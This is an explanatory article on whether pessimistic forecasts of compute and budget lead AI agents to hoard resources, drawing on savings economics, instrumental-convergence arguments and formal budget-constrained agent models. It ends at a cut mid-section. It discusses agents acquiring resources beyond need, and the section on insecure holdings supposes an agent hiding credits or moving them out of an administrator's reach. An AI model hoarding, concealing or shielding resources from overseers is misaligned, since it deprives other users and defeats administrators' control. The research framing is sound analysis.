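# Pessimistic forecasts of future compute and budget as a cause of resource hoarding by AI agents

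## What the claim says and what counts as hoarding

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in a loop. The model chooses a step, a tool such as a file editor or web browser carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next step. Each step uses computing power ("compute"), money and time, and most agents have a limited supply of each. Resource hoarding means acquiring or holding back more of a resource than the task can reasonably be expected to need, when doing so harms the task or others. One suggested cause is pessimism about future supply, because an agent that expects to run short has a reason to save what it has and acquire more while it can.

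A hypothetical coding agent is moving a company's software to a new database and shares a pool of compute with two other agents. It has a million tokens today (tokens are the small units of text that language models read and write), but a message about budget cuts leads it to expect a much smaller allocation tomorrow. It could carry on as before. It could also set tokens aside, or request a bigger share while bigger shares are still available, and the other two agents would then have less.

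This kind of competition does happen. *HiveMind* (2026), a paper on scheduling, describes a day in April 2026 when 11 coding agents ran at once. Three failed with connection errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens, and all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart. Those agents competed by accident, whereas the hypothetical agent acts on a forecast.

### Tokens, windows and budgets

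A token covers three or four characters, or roughly three quarters of an English word, according to a developer's blog post, *Understanding Claude Code's Context Window* (2025). Code uses more tokens than prose because of its special characters and long compound names. Model providers generally bill by the token, so a token count measures both how much work an agent has done and much of that work's cost.

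The context window is the largest amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory in its documentation page *Context windows*, and gives a capacity of up to a million tokens. Earlier messages stay in the window, so a long task steadily fills it, and an agent near the limit may have to summarize older material before it can continue.

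A token budget is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model may still read or write in a task. In Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer sets a total (64,000 tokens in the example), and the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final output all count against it. An agent can therefore use up almost all of its budget while it still has plenty of room in its context window.

A compute allocation is a share of the computing hardware. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) lists several ways to sell one, including hardware dedicated to a single customer, reserved capacity with a guaranteed rate of output, and priority service with shorter delays. A cut in allocation could mean fewer tokens, or the same number of tokens delivered more slowly.

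Money budgets work much as they do for people, except that running out stops work more abruptly. *RSIGym* (2026) describes an environment where an agent does AI research and pays for what it uses. The agent sees the cost of each call and can check its balance at any time. When the balance reaches zero, all paid work stops, including any training run in progress. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens it uses for reasoning, from its external budget, which is the money, time or inventory its actions commit. An agent can hoard either kind.

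*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes resource limits from resource budgets. An operating system enforces a limit from outside, whatever the program is trying to do, whereas an agent has to reason about a budget and decide what the goal is worth. Pessimism can only matter for budgets, because a limit gives the agent nothing to forecast.

### From a forecast to a reserve

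The claimed causal chain starts with a resource forecast, the agent's belief about how much compute, money, time or access it will have later. A lower forecast raises the value of each unit kept for later, since that unit would go to essential work that would otherwise lack resources. The agent then saves more of what it has, or acquires more.

Some figures make this concrete. Suppose the database job needs 300,000 tokens today and 500,000 tomorrow, and the usual allocation of 500,000 will arrive in the morning. Out of its million, the agent can finish today's work and hand 700,000 back to the pool. Now suppose it expects only 100,000 tomorrow. It foresees a gap of 400,000 and has a reason to keep that much. If *N* is what the agent expects to need later and *A* is what it expects to receive, the reserve that closes the gap is

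*R* = max(0, *N* − *A*).

*N* is the need forecast, the agent's belief about how much of a resource the rest of its task will take. An agent can be pessimistic about either term. If it expects to receive 500,000 tomorrow but thinks the remaining work will take 900,000, the gap is the same 400,000. Someone who sees only the reserve can't tell which belief produced it, but the remedy depends on which one did, because a promise about tomorrow's allocation corrects *A* and doesn't change *N*. Lin and colleagues asked agents, partway through a task, how much budget the rest would take, and compared these forecasts with what the agents went on to use. The forecasts were more often too low, which is the opposite of the error that would cause hoarding.

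A forecast is pessimistic here if the agent expects fewer resources or greater needs than the evidence warrants. An agent that expects fewer resources because it read a genuine notice of a cut is well informed, not pessimistic. An agent has a forecast if it states a figure or acts as if it believed one, whether or not it feels anything.

A pessimistic forecast leads an agent to hoard only if several conditions hold. First, unspent tokens must carry over to the next day. If they expire at midnight, the agent cannot save them, and the same forecast becomes a reason to do as much work as possible tonight. Second, there must be work left for tomorrow. Third, the agent must let its budget affect what it does, which some agents do not. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports a test in which an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.77 searches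 with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.24 with a budget of 100. An agent that responds so little to its present budget is unlikely to respond to a forecast of its future one.

### Telling hoarding from a justified reserve

A reserve is any stock that an agent holds back for later use, whether excessive or not. The formula above covers only the expected gap, so an agent that is unsure about *N* or *A* may reasonably keep a margin on top (economists call this precautionary saving). A reserve is excessive if it is larger than the formula gives, using the figures that the agent's evidence supported at the time, plus a reasonable margin for doubt. The excess counts as hoarding if it harms the task or someone else. A reserve that is never used may still have been right to keep, given the evidence the agent had.

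To apply the test, an observer needs to know how much the agent holds and how much it could reasonably expect to need, given what it was due to receive. A large leftover stock is weak evidence of hoarding by itself. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 in credits for model calls to answer a research question and write a paper. Two runs ended with more than half of the credits unspent, although the agents could check their balance at any time and the researchers had encouraged them to use what remained. One agent declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again, and it had no later work to save for. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the underspending to poor calibration about what an agent can do in a few hours, which seems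 a better explanation than hoarding. Another run, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, would have benefited from a larger reserve. It used up the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left and only a few hundred dollars set aside for writing.

The observer also needs to know whether holding back resources harmed the task, and the same experiment gives a reason not to assume it did. The expert reviewers objected mainly to the agents' judgment in choosing experiments and data, so spending the rest of the money might not have produced better papers.

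The harm to others depends heavily on whether the holder releases what it does not use. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, studied agents on a cloud service that reserves a separate virtual machine for every conversation. Conversations lasted 33 seconds on average, but the service kept each machine reserved for another 15 minutes unless the customer's software closed the conversation. Without prompt closing, the same traffic tied up 28 times as many machines. A default timer caused this and no agent chose it, although the numbers alone resemble large-scale hoarding. The harm is also uncertain, because Sreenivasa counts what the customer holds, which uses up the customer's own quota, and notes that a provider can pack many idle virtual machines onto one physical machine. The harm is easier to see in the database case, where the other two agents lose a day's work if the agent keeps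 400,000 tokens it does not need while they wait, but almost nothing if it returns the tokens within the hour.

### Other responses to an expected shortage

An agent that expects to run short of resources might respond in any of the following ways, not just by saving or acquiring them.

| Response | What the coding agent would do | What its records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Economizing | Read fewer files and combine several tool calls into one step | Slower spending, with the work still getting done |
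| Rushing | Skip tests to finish before the cut | An early finish and more faults |
| Abandoning the task | Report that the job is no longer possible, or just stop | Unspent tokens and an unfinished job |
| Gambling | Stake most of its tokens on one long-shot rewrite | A burst of spending, then success or total failure |
| Asking for more | Request a larger allocation and give reasons | An open request that someone can refuse |

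Developers usually want agents to respond by economizing, and training can encourage this. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that training agents on rewards tied to a stated budget made them better at finishing within it. Before that training, a nine-billion-parameter model kept to its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* similarly recommends that an agent close to exhausting its resources simplify its approach, accept lower quality or negotiate for more.

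A well-known form of rushing in language models is what developers call context anxiety, where a model cuts its work short because it believes, often wrongly, that it is running out of tokens. Abandoning a task can be good judgment if the task really is hopeless, and Lin and colleagues treat the ability to say so early as part of budget awareness. Gambling makes sense when the remaining budget is too small for careful work to succeed and a near miss is worth no more than a complete failure.

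Some of these are easy to mistake for hoarding. An agent that gives up leaves tokens unspent, much as a hoarder does. Asking for more can also be the first step in hoarding, though an open request lets a person or scheduler weigh it against everyone else's needs.

### The general argument for acquiring resources

The idea that AI systems might accumulate resources predates today's agents and originally had nothing to do with pessimism. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, including a drive to acquire resources. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. More space, time, matter and energy would help with almost any goal, including chess, and the goal itself gives the robot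 no reason to avoid hurting others to get them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which is that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources. If it gave up nothing to get them, it could always use more to recheck that it had really made 32. But Bostrom also allowed that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to get or use them, or whose rivals have already taken everything available.

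In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) apply the argument to agents like today's. An agent with no compute cannot run, and with more compute it can run more copies of itself, reason for longer and remember more. They stress that the argument only requires an agent to recognize that it will fail without resources, not to care about its own existence.

Researchers disagree about how general the thesis is. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested it using decision theory and concluded that an agent with randomly chosen desires is no more likely than not to make choices that promote resource acquisition. One reply is that his models leave out the most important situation, in which an agent first gathers means and later uses them. Much of this dispute doesn't affect the forecast claim, which concerns agents with known jobs. The database job needs tokens whether or not most goals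 favor acquiring resources.

The forecast claim adds that an agent's reason to hold resources grows stronger or weaker with what it expects to have later. Omohundro (2013) argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a rational system will divide its resources among its parts until a little more would be worth the same in each part. Applying that rule to today and tomorrow gives the chain described above. If the agent expects to be poorer tomorrow, a token will be worth more then, so it should save some of today's tokens.

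The general argument also gives agents motives for acquiring resources that a better forecast would not remove. Omohundro noted that acquiring resources early benefits a system because it can use them for longer and keep others from getting them first. An agent that grabs compute today may therefore expect no shortage later. To show that pessimism is the cause, an experimenter has to change only the forecast and keep the agent's goal, current resources and actual need the same. If the agent holds the same amount whatever it expects, the claim that pessimism causes hoarding is false for that agent, even if Omohundro and Bostrom are right about why it wants resources at all.

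## What the economics of saving predicts

Economists have long studied how a household's forecast of its future income affects how much it saves today. Their basic model covers two periods and varies only the forecast, keeping the saver's goal and present income fixed, so it shows how pessimism alone leads to a larger reserve. The same model applies to an AI agent that divides compute between today and tomorrow, provided that the agent values compute in the way the model assumes.

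### Saving for a poorer tomorrow

Suppose an agent has 100 units of compute today and will receive *y* units tomorrow. It can carry over any amount *s*, without paying for storage and without earning interest. If using *c* units in a day is worth *u*(*c*) to the agent, it chooses *s* to maximize

*u*(100 − *s*) + E[*u*(*s* + *y*)],

where E stands for the average over the values that the agent thinks *y* might take, weighted by their probabilities. Economists usually assume that *u* rises with *c* but flattens out, so that each extra unit is worth something, though less than the one before. An agent with such a function is risk-averse: it prefers 50 units for certain to an even chance of 0 or 100.

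At the best choice of *s*, the agent can't gain by moving one more unit from today to tomorrow. The last unit it uses today must therefore be worth as much as it expects one more unit to be worth tomorrow:

*u*′(100 − *s*) = E[*u*′(*s* + *y*)].

Here *u*′ is marginal utility, the value of one more unit. A lower forecast of *y* raises only the right side, because the agent expects to have less tomorrow and units are worth more when they are scarce. A saved unit is then worth more than a unit used today, so the agent saves more until the two sides are equal again.

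If the agent is certain about *y*, the equation holds only when it uses the same amount on both days, which gives *s* = (100 − *y*)/2. An agent that expects 100 saves nothing, and one that expects 60 saves 20 and uses 80 each day. This holds for every risk-averse agent, however quickly its *u* flattens. The agent here saves half of the expected fall, whereas the agent with the database job saved enough to cover its whole shortfall of 400,000 tokens. That agent had already covered today's work and faced a fixed requirement tomorrow, so it had no reason to spread the shortfall over both days.

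### Uncertainty and prudence

The shape of *u* begins to matter once the agent is unsure about *y*. As an illustration, take log utility, *u*(*c*) = ln *c*, under which one more unit is worth 1/*c*. Let tomorrow's income be 20 or 100 with equal probability, so that its average is still 60. The condition becomes

1/(100 − *s*) = ½ · 1/(*s* + 20) + ½ · 1/(*s* + 100),

and its solution is about 29. The first 20 units answer the expected fall from 100 to 60. The other 9 are precautionary saving, which the agent does only because it is unsure.

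The agent saves the extra 9 units because the bad case raises the value of a saved unit by more than the good case lowers it. If it saved only 20, it would have either 40 or 120 units tomorrow. One more unit would be worth 1/40 (0.025) in the bad case and 1/120 (about 0.008) in the good case, or about 0.017 on average. With a certain 80 units, one more would be worth only 0.0125.

Quadratic utility removes this effect. Under *u*(*c*) = 500*c* − *c*², one more unit is worth 500 − 2*c*, which falls in a straight line as *c* rises. It is worth 420 at 40 units and 260 at 120, and the average of these, 340, is its value at 80. The agent is still risk-averse, but it saves 20 whether its income is a certain 60 or a gamble that averages 60.

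| Forecast of tomorrow's income | Average | Saving with log utility | Saving with quadratic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 for certain | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Even chance of 20 or 100 | 60 | 29 | 20 |
| Even chance of 20 or 220 | 120 | 25 | 0 |

Prudence, a positive third derivative of *u*, separates the two columns. It means marginal utility falls steeply when resources are scarce and more gently when they are plentiful. *Saving and Uncertainty* (Leland, 1968) was the first paper to show that risk-averse people save more when their income becomes more variable around the same average if they are also prudent, and that risk aversion alone is not enough. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) reached a similar result by assuming that people mind a given risk less when they expect to be richer, which implies prudence in a model like this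 one. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1990) gave a measure of the strength of prudence, −*u*‴/*u*″, modeled on the standard measure of risk aversion.

Kimball's approach can also restate a risk as a sure loss. In the example, an even chance of 20 or 100 leads to the same saving as a certain income of 42. A reserve of 29 could therefore result from either a firm forecast of 42 or uncertainty between 20 and 100.

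In the table's last row, the agent expects more tomorrow than it has today, yet it saves more than an agent that is certain of receiving 60. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) proves more generally that very prudent agents can spend less now when their expected income rises but also becomes more uncertain. An agent can thus build a large reserve even when its average forecast is optimistic, if it thinks the bad case is likely enough.

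A justified reserve may include a margin for doubt, and the model gives its size. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of receiving 20 and a 90% chance of receiving 100. The log-utility agent should then save about 11, of which 4 is because the average is slightly below 100 and 7 is precaution. If it wrongly thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, it saves 29. The extra 18 is due to pessimism, and saving it is hoarding if another agent needed those units.

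Prudence may matter less when the only risk is a loss, such as a budget cut. Ventura and Horioka (2025), in *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?*, point out that job loss, illness and accidents can lower income but not raise it. In their example, a consumer with quadratic utility has an income of 20 in each period but faces an even chance of losing all of the later income. This consumer saves 5 without being prudent. But the threat also lowers average later income from 20 to 10, and the consumer would save the same 5 if the later income were a certain 10. All of the saving is therefore a response to the lower average, and none of it is precautionary in the narrow sense. Ventura and Horioka also show that prudence affects how much the consumer saves. With log utility, which implies prudence, the consumer would save about 7.8.

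### Acquiring before the supply closes

An agent may expect an ample budget tomorrow but doubt that it will be able to spend it. The provider might run out of machines, or the administrator might stop approving requests. The agent can guard against these risks by buying compute early, but not by saving money.

Suppose the agent is sure to need one more unit tomorrow, and the unit will then be worth 3 to it. The unit costs 1 whether the agent buys it today or tomorrow, and storing it overnight costs 0.2. Buying today yields 3 − 1 − 0.2 = 1.8 for certain. If *p* is the probability that the supply closes overnight, waiting yields 2 with probability 1 − *p* and otherwise nothing. Buying early is the better choice if

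1.8 > 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.1.

More generally, the threshold is the storage cost divided by the gain from having the unit (its value minus its price). For a unit worth 11, buying early would be justified at any risk above 2%, so agents should be quickest to stock up on whatever they cannot work without.

An agent that puts the chance of a cut-off at 30% expects only 1.4 from waiting, so it buys. If the true chance is 5%, waiting would have been worth 1.9, and the agent loses just 0.1 per unit by buying. Buying early loses at most the 0.2 the agent pays for storage, whereas waiting can lose up to 1.8 if the supply closes. An agent that doubts its own forecast therefore has good reason to lean toward buying, and it will learn little from its small losses when it is wrong.

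Others may lose much more. If another agent loses 0.5 for each unit the first agent takes early, buying early benefits the two together only when the chance of a cut-off exceeds 35%. An agent that correctly estimates the chance at 30% would still buy early because it does not count the other agent's loss, so an accurate forecast would not stop the hoarding in this case.

The result also depends on the agent being sure it will need the unit. If there is only an even chance that it will, and it can't resell or return what it doesn't use, buying early yields 0.3 on average and waiting yields 1 − *p*. The threshold for buying early then rises from 10% to 70%. An agent that overestimates its needs will therefore stock up against cut-offs it would otherwise ignore.

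None of these calculations requires risk aversion, let alone prudence. An agent that maximizes its average payoff will buy early once the risk passes the threshold. In everyday life, the motive to save for a leaner season often overlaps with the motive to acquire goods before they become hard to get. Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) describes a prudent person who stores some fruit and eggs for the winter, when they will be scarce, although they don't improve by keeping.

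### Spending when holdings are insecure

Saving and buying early make sense only if the agent expects to keep what it holds and to still be running when it wants to use it. If it doubts either, pessimism can lead it to use its resources sooner instead of hoarding them. Marshall blamed the thriftlessness of earlier times largely on insecurity. He wrote that a peasant who saved a little wealth and lost it to someone stronger was a warning to the neighbors "to enjoy their pleasure and their rest when they could".

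Sandmo compared this passage with a remark by the economist Kenneth Boulding, who expected a man with an uncertain job to save more than a man with a safe one. Marshall and Boulding seem to disagree about whether insecurity encourages thrift because they describe different risks. Savings protect Boulding's worker because he is unsure of his future income, which economists call income risk. Marshall's peasant faces capital risk, meaning that he is unsure of keeping his savings and can lose more the more he saves.

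The log-utility agent with a certain income of 60 tomorrow saves 20 if its savings are safe, about 9 if there is a 25% chance that an administrator will reclaim everything it has carried over, and nothing if that chance is 40%. The figures are the same if the risk is that the whole task will be canceled overnight, because leftover units would then be useless. Storage costs and impatience also limit reserves. An agent that gives tomorrow only 60% of the weight it gives today would save nothing even if its savings were safe. *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth* describes "buffer-stock" savers of this less patient kind, who hold wealth mainly to protect against near-term shocks.

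Capital risk can also encourage saving. In the example, the threat of confiscation makes the return on the agent's savings riskier and also lowers its average. Sandmo studied a return that becomes riskier while its average stays the same, for a saver with no other income later, and found two opposing effects. The added risk makes each saved unit less attractive, which discourages saving, but it also raises the danger of ending up with very little, which encourages it. In the family of utility functions that economists use most, the two effects cancel for log utility. When the risk rises, savers whose utility flattens faster than log utility save more, and those whose utility flattens more slowly save less.

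A saver may also be able to move wealth somewhere safer. *Precautionary Saving and Capital Risk* (Selden and Wei, 2024) studies a consumer who can hold both a safe asset and a risky one. When the risky asset becomes riskier, the consumer saves more in total only if they strongly prefer steady spending over time. But for the increases in risk covered in the paper, a consumer who keeps total saving fixed always moves some of it into the safe asset.

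An AI agent could do something similar by moving credits to an account that the administrator can't reach, or by turning them into a prepaid reservation that no one can cancel. It could also hide the credits. Marshall mentions that French peasants in the eighteenth century could escape the tax collector only by appearing poor. Hiding credits would worry developers more than ordinary saving does, because the agent's balance would look low.

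An agent that expects its task to end early still has reason to save if it isn't certain. *Precautionary Saving and Accidental Bequests* models people who don't know when they will die, and who save to avoid poverty in case they live longer than expected. Suppose the log-utility agent thinks there is a 70% chance that its task will end tonight, and expects no further income if the task continues. It saves 23 of its 100 units, but would save none if it were certain that the task would end.

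A notice that "budgets will be cut" could therefore produce very different behavior depending on how the agent interprets it.

| What the agent expects | What it has reason to do |
|---|---|
| A smaller allocation tomorrow | Save |
| An end to purchases or approvals | Acquire early |
| Confiscation of unspent compute, or an early end to the task | Spend now, or move its holdings out of reach |

An agent that does not save after such a notice may have concluded that its unspent tokens were about to disappear, so the absence of saving does not show that it ignores forecasts.

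### Agents that only need to finish

The analogy with households is weakest in assuming that each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. Developers often score agents on whether they complete a task, with no credit for coming close or for leftover compute. Suppose the agent has a separate job each day that takes exactly 80 units. If it is certain to receive 60 units tomorrow, it should save 20 today and finish both jobs, as before.

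If the agent's income will instead be 20 or 100, saving is pointless. Carrying over 20 units would give it only 40 in the bad case, too few for the next job, and in the good case it wouldn't need the savings. If it put aside the 29 units that a prudent saver would, it would have only 71 left for today's job and would fail it. Uncertainty therefore removes the reason to save here, although it raised saving in the household model.

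The amount of work left also limits how much an agent of this kind wants to save. The agent with the database job needs 500,000 tokens tomorrow, so even if it expects to receive none, it has no use for a reserve of more than 500,000. A higher forecast of its needs could raise that limit, so mistakes about the remaining work are potentially more serious than mistakes about the next allocation.

The objection is weaker when the agent doesn't know exactly how much a job will take, because pass-or-fail scoring can then produce prudence, depending on how job sizes are distributed. Each extra unit raises the chance of having enough, and that chance serves as *u*. If the job is equally likely to take any amount from 0 to 200 units, every unit adds half a percentage point and the agent has no reason to shift units from one day to the other. If job sizes instead follow an exponential distribution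 with an average of 100, so that small jobs are common and large ones increasingly rare, the chance of finishing with *c* units is 1 − *e*^(−*c*/100), which is a prudent function. With an even chance of 20 or 100 units tomorrow, this agent saves about 24, including 4 for precaution.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AI systems safer by training them to treat money and compute as having diminishing marginal utility, ideally with the same function, 1 − *e*^(−*αw*), where *w* is wealth and *α* sets the degree of risk aversion. An AI with these preferences would rather accept a modest payment that it will probably receive than gamble on seizing something far larger. If it also applied the function to what it could spend each day, it would be prudent, and its precautionary reserve would not shrink as it grew richer. Applying the function to daily spending is an extra assumption, because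 *w* in the proposal includes the value of future payments, so moving a unit from today to tomorrow leaves *w* unchanged. Still, developers who train agents to avoid large gambles should check whether the training also makes the agents hold more in reserve.

### What language models' choices suggest

Evidence on whether language models are risk-averse is mixed. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a guaranteed number of points and an even chance of 20 or 0 points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 points. GPT-5.6 valued it at about 9.5, which counts as indifference to risk on the experiment's scale. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly calculate the average number of points from each option and choose the larger one.

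A risk-neutral agent values every unit equally, so in the two-period model a forecast of lower income gives it no reason to save. Even a tiny storage cost would reduce its reserve to zero. It would still buy early if it thought its supply might be cut off. If the trend toward risk neutrality continues, expecting a possible cut-off should therefore be a more reliable cause of stockpiling than forecasting lower income.

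The trend has exceptions. When choosing for themselves, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more cautious if the experimenters told them that their points would determine how many extra GPU cores (processing units) they received for future tasks, but GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did not. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.6, also grew more risk-averse as the sums at stake rose from $10 to $10 million. Some models refused to risk crossing a stated threshold for a bad outcome, such as the point at which a bridge closes, and their choices barely changed when the experimenters reworded the scenario. These models behaved more like the all-or-nothing agent than the household saver. Many agents face a similar threshold in their own budgets, because their work ends when the balance reaches zero. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* finds that such a rule can change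 an agent's attitude to risk.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. The models chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out a calculation. This may explain some of the risk aversion, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier OpenAI models were closer to risk neutrality when they could reason before answering. Buchanan and Foster also used fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) to give an open model a chosen level of risk aversion, which suggests that developers can change a model's default attitude to risk.

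Neither result is evidence of prudence. Buchanan and Foster estimated risk aversion by assuming quadratic utility, which rules out prudence. Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles measure how much a model will give up to avoid a risk, but not the curvature of its marginal utility. A direct test would tell the agent that it will end up with either 40 or 120 units, then have it choose which of those outcomes to combine with a fair coin toss for 20 more or 20 fewer. A prudent agent adds the coin toss to the 120, where the risk lowers its expected utility less, while an agent with quadratic utility is indifferent.

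Language models also depart from the theory when they give advice about saving. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compared a language model's recommendations with a standard economic model of saving over a lifetime. In the economic model, people who lose their jobs draw on their reserves, so their spending barely falls. The language model used simple rules for saving and withdrawal, and the spending it recommended closely followed income. An agent that managed its own tokens this way would do less work when its allocation fell, even if it had a reserve. However, advice to households is only indirect evidence of how a model would treat its own budget.

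Training could also lead an agent to keep large reserves without any explicit forecast. Kaplowitz (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior*, simulated consumers who learn by trial and error how valuable it is to hold different amounts of money. They start with the correct values and revise them with experience. Those who have been unemployed more often later save more than others with the same current income and assets, even though they have not changed their estimate of the chance of losing a job. Developers also train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, and an agent that often ran short of resources during training might keep large reserves afterward, regardless of what it is told about its future budget.

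A windfall could help distinguish such a habit from a pessimistic forecast. In Kaplowitz's analysis, consumers who come to think unemployment is more likely spend less overall and a smaller share of any windfall. The trial-and-error learners also spend less overall, but they spend a larger share of a windfall. Among the unemployed, those who previously had few assets spent 50% of a transfer, while those who had many spent 34%. An experimenter could give an agent with a large reserve some unexpected tokens and see how many it uses.

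## Formal models of agents that stop when their budget is gone

A household in the saving model can continue after a very bad day, but an AI agent whose balance reaches zero may not get another step. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, by Daniel Jarne Ornia and colleagues at Oxford, analyzes how being stopped when the budget runs out changes a rational agent's choices. Unlike the prudent savers of economic theory, the agent in the paper has no built-in attitude to risk. The stopping rule alone makes it very cautious in some situations and reckless in others.

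### How the model works

Two papers model such agents using a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with different payoffs. In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (2022), the player has a budget and must stop as soon as it reaches zero. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) uses a similar rule, but the player's objective also includes a term for avoiding ruin, with an adjustable weight. Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't include avoiding ruin in the objective, so any caution their agent shows comes from the stopping rule. They assume that the agent knows the probability of every outcome and can plan ahead perfectly.

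At each step the agent picks an action, receives a random reward *r*, which may be negative, and adds it to its budget *b*. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops and collects no more rewards. The budget can't go below zero, so an agent with 10 units that suffers a loss of 100 loses only 10. Its effective reward is therefore max(−*b*, *r*). This is limited liability, the same protection that keeps shareholders in a failed company from losing more than they invested.

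With *n* steps left, the value of an action to the agent is

E[max(−*b*, *r*)] + Σ P(*b*′) *V*ₙ₋₁(*b*′),

where the sum covers every positive budget *b*′ that the action might lead to, P(*b*′) is the probability of reaching it, and *V*ₙ₋₁(*b*′) is the most the agent can expect to gain from there. The first part reflects limited liability and encourages risk, because it ignores any loss beyond the budget. The second part reflects survival and encourages caution, because an agent with nothing left has no future rewards.

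The effective rewards always add up to the change in the budget, so an agent that maximizes them maximizes its expected final budget. The model therefore assumes that the agent wants a larger budget. By contrast, the agent with the database job needs tokens only to produce the finished database its developers want.

### An assistant with an impatient user

Jarne Ornia and colleagues illustrate the model with an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction runs out, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme (very detailed) answer.

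| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Average effective reward with a budget of 10 | Chance of surviving the step with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 | 90% |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 | 95% |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but if the assistant has a budget of 10 and one step left, it gives the extreme answer. Limited liability cuts the expected loss on a very bad extreme answer from 5 to 0.5, but on a bad moderate answer only from 2 to 1. On the last step, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50.

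The choice changes if the conversation has hundreds of steps to go. The assistant then benefits from raising its budget above 20, where one bad moderate answer can no longer end the conversation. It can get from 10 to 21 without risk by asking for more detail 11 times. One extreme answer and one request for detail would get it there in two steps, but with a 5% chance of ending the conversation. The safe route takes nine more steps and loses about 63 in satisfaction, at 7 per step. The risky route loses an average of 5% of all later satisfaction, or about 0.35 per remaining step. By this rough estimate, the safe route is better when more than about 180 steps remain. In the optimal policies that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, the agent likewise stops using the risky action somewhere between 100 and 200 steps.

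A pessimistic belief about the budget can therefore push the assistant in either direction. Suppose the assistant has a real budget of 60 but may believe it has only 10.

| Steps left | Choice if it believes it has 60 | Choice if it believes it has 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate answer | Extreme answer |
| 300 | Moderate answer | Ask for more detail |

Either mistake leaves the user worse off. Pessimism about time also matters. An assistant with a budget of 10 and 300 steps left should ask for more detail, but it will gamble if it wrongly expects to be shut down after this step.

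Applying this model to pessimistic forecasts involves some inference. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study agents that know their budget and horizon, so they do not model pessimism itself. Their agent's only income is its rewards, so the model does not directly represent a forecast that a future top-up will be small. Such a forecast should still affect the agent in much the same way as a smaller budget today.

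### What the theorems guarantee

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove several similar general results. Under Lemma 1, an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest average reward. A budget that could cover the worst possible loss at every remaining step is always large enough, so the agent needs less as the end approaches. They write in one summary sentence that large budgets encourage risk aversion, but the lemma implies that large budgets make the agent risk-neutral.

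Theorem 1 concerns agents with low budgets. Let *β* be the least by which the safest action improves the agent's chance of surviving the next step, and *ε* the most immediate reward the agent might give up by choosing it. Let *H* and *L* be the values of continuing from the best and worst positive budgets. The agent is certain to play safe if

*βH* ≥ *ε* + (*H* − *L*).

(The theorem as printed defines *ε* with the opposite sign, but its proof requires the sign used here.) The condition does not include the length of the horizon. Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue informally that *H* grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps left, while *H* − *L* grows more slowly because an agent with a low budget can usually recover within a few steps. Where recovery is slow or impossible, a long horizon may not lead to caution.

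Theorem 2 considers the agent's chance *P* of lasting until the end. If *G* is its average gain when it does last, a plan is worth

*PG* − (1 − *P*)*b*,

since an agent that fails loses exactly the budget it has now. A safer plan is therefore better if the increase in *P*, multiplied by *b*, is at least as large as the fall in *PG*.

Theorem 3 gives a condition for gambling when the budget is so small that any bad outcome would exhaust it. The agent compares actions by their good outcomes alone if the most optimistic action's advantage outweighs the remaining budget and the future rewards at stake. On the last step there are no future rewards, so the advantage only has to be at least as large as the budget.

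The conditions in all three theorems are sufficient but not necessary, and agents can become cautious or reckless well outside them. For example, on its last step the assistant prefers the extreme answer for budgets up to 50, but Theorem 3 guarantees this only for budgets up to 0.5.

### What more budget is worth

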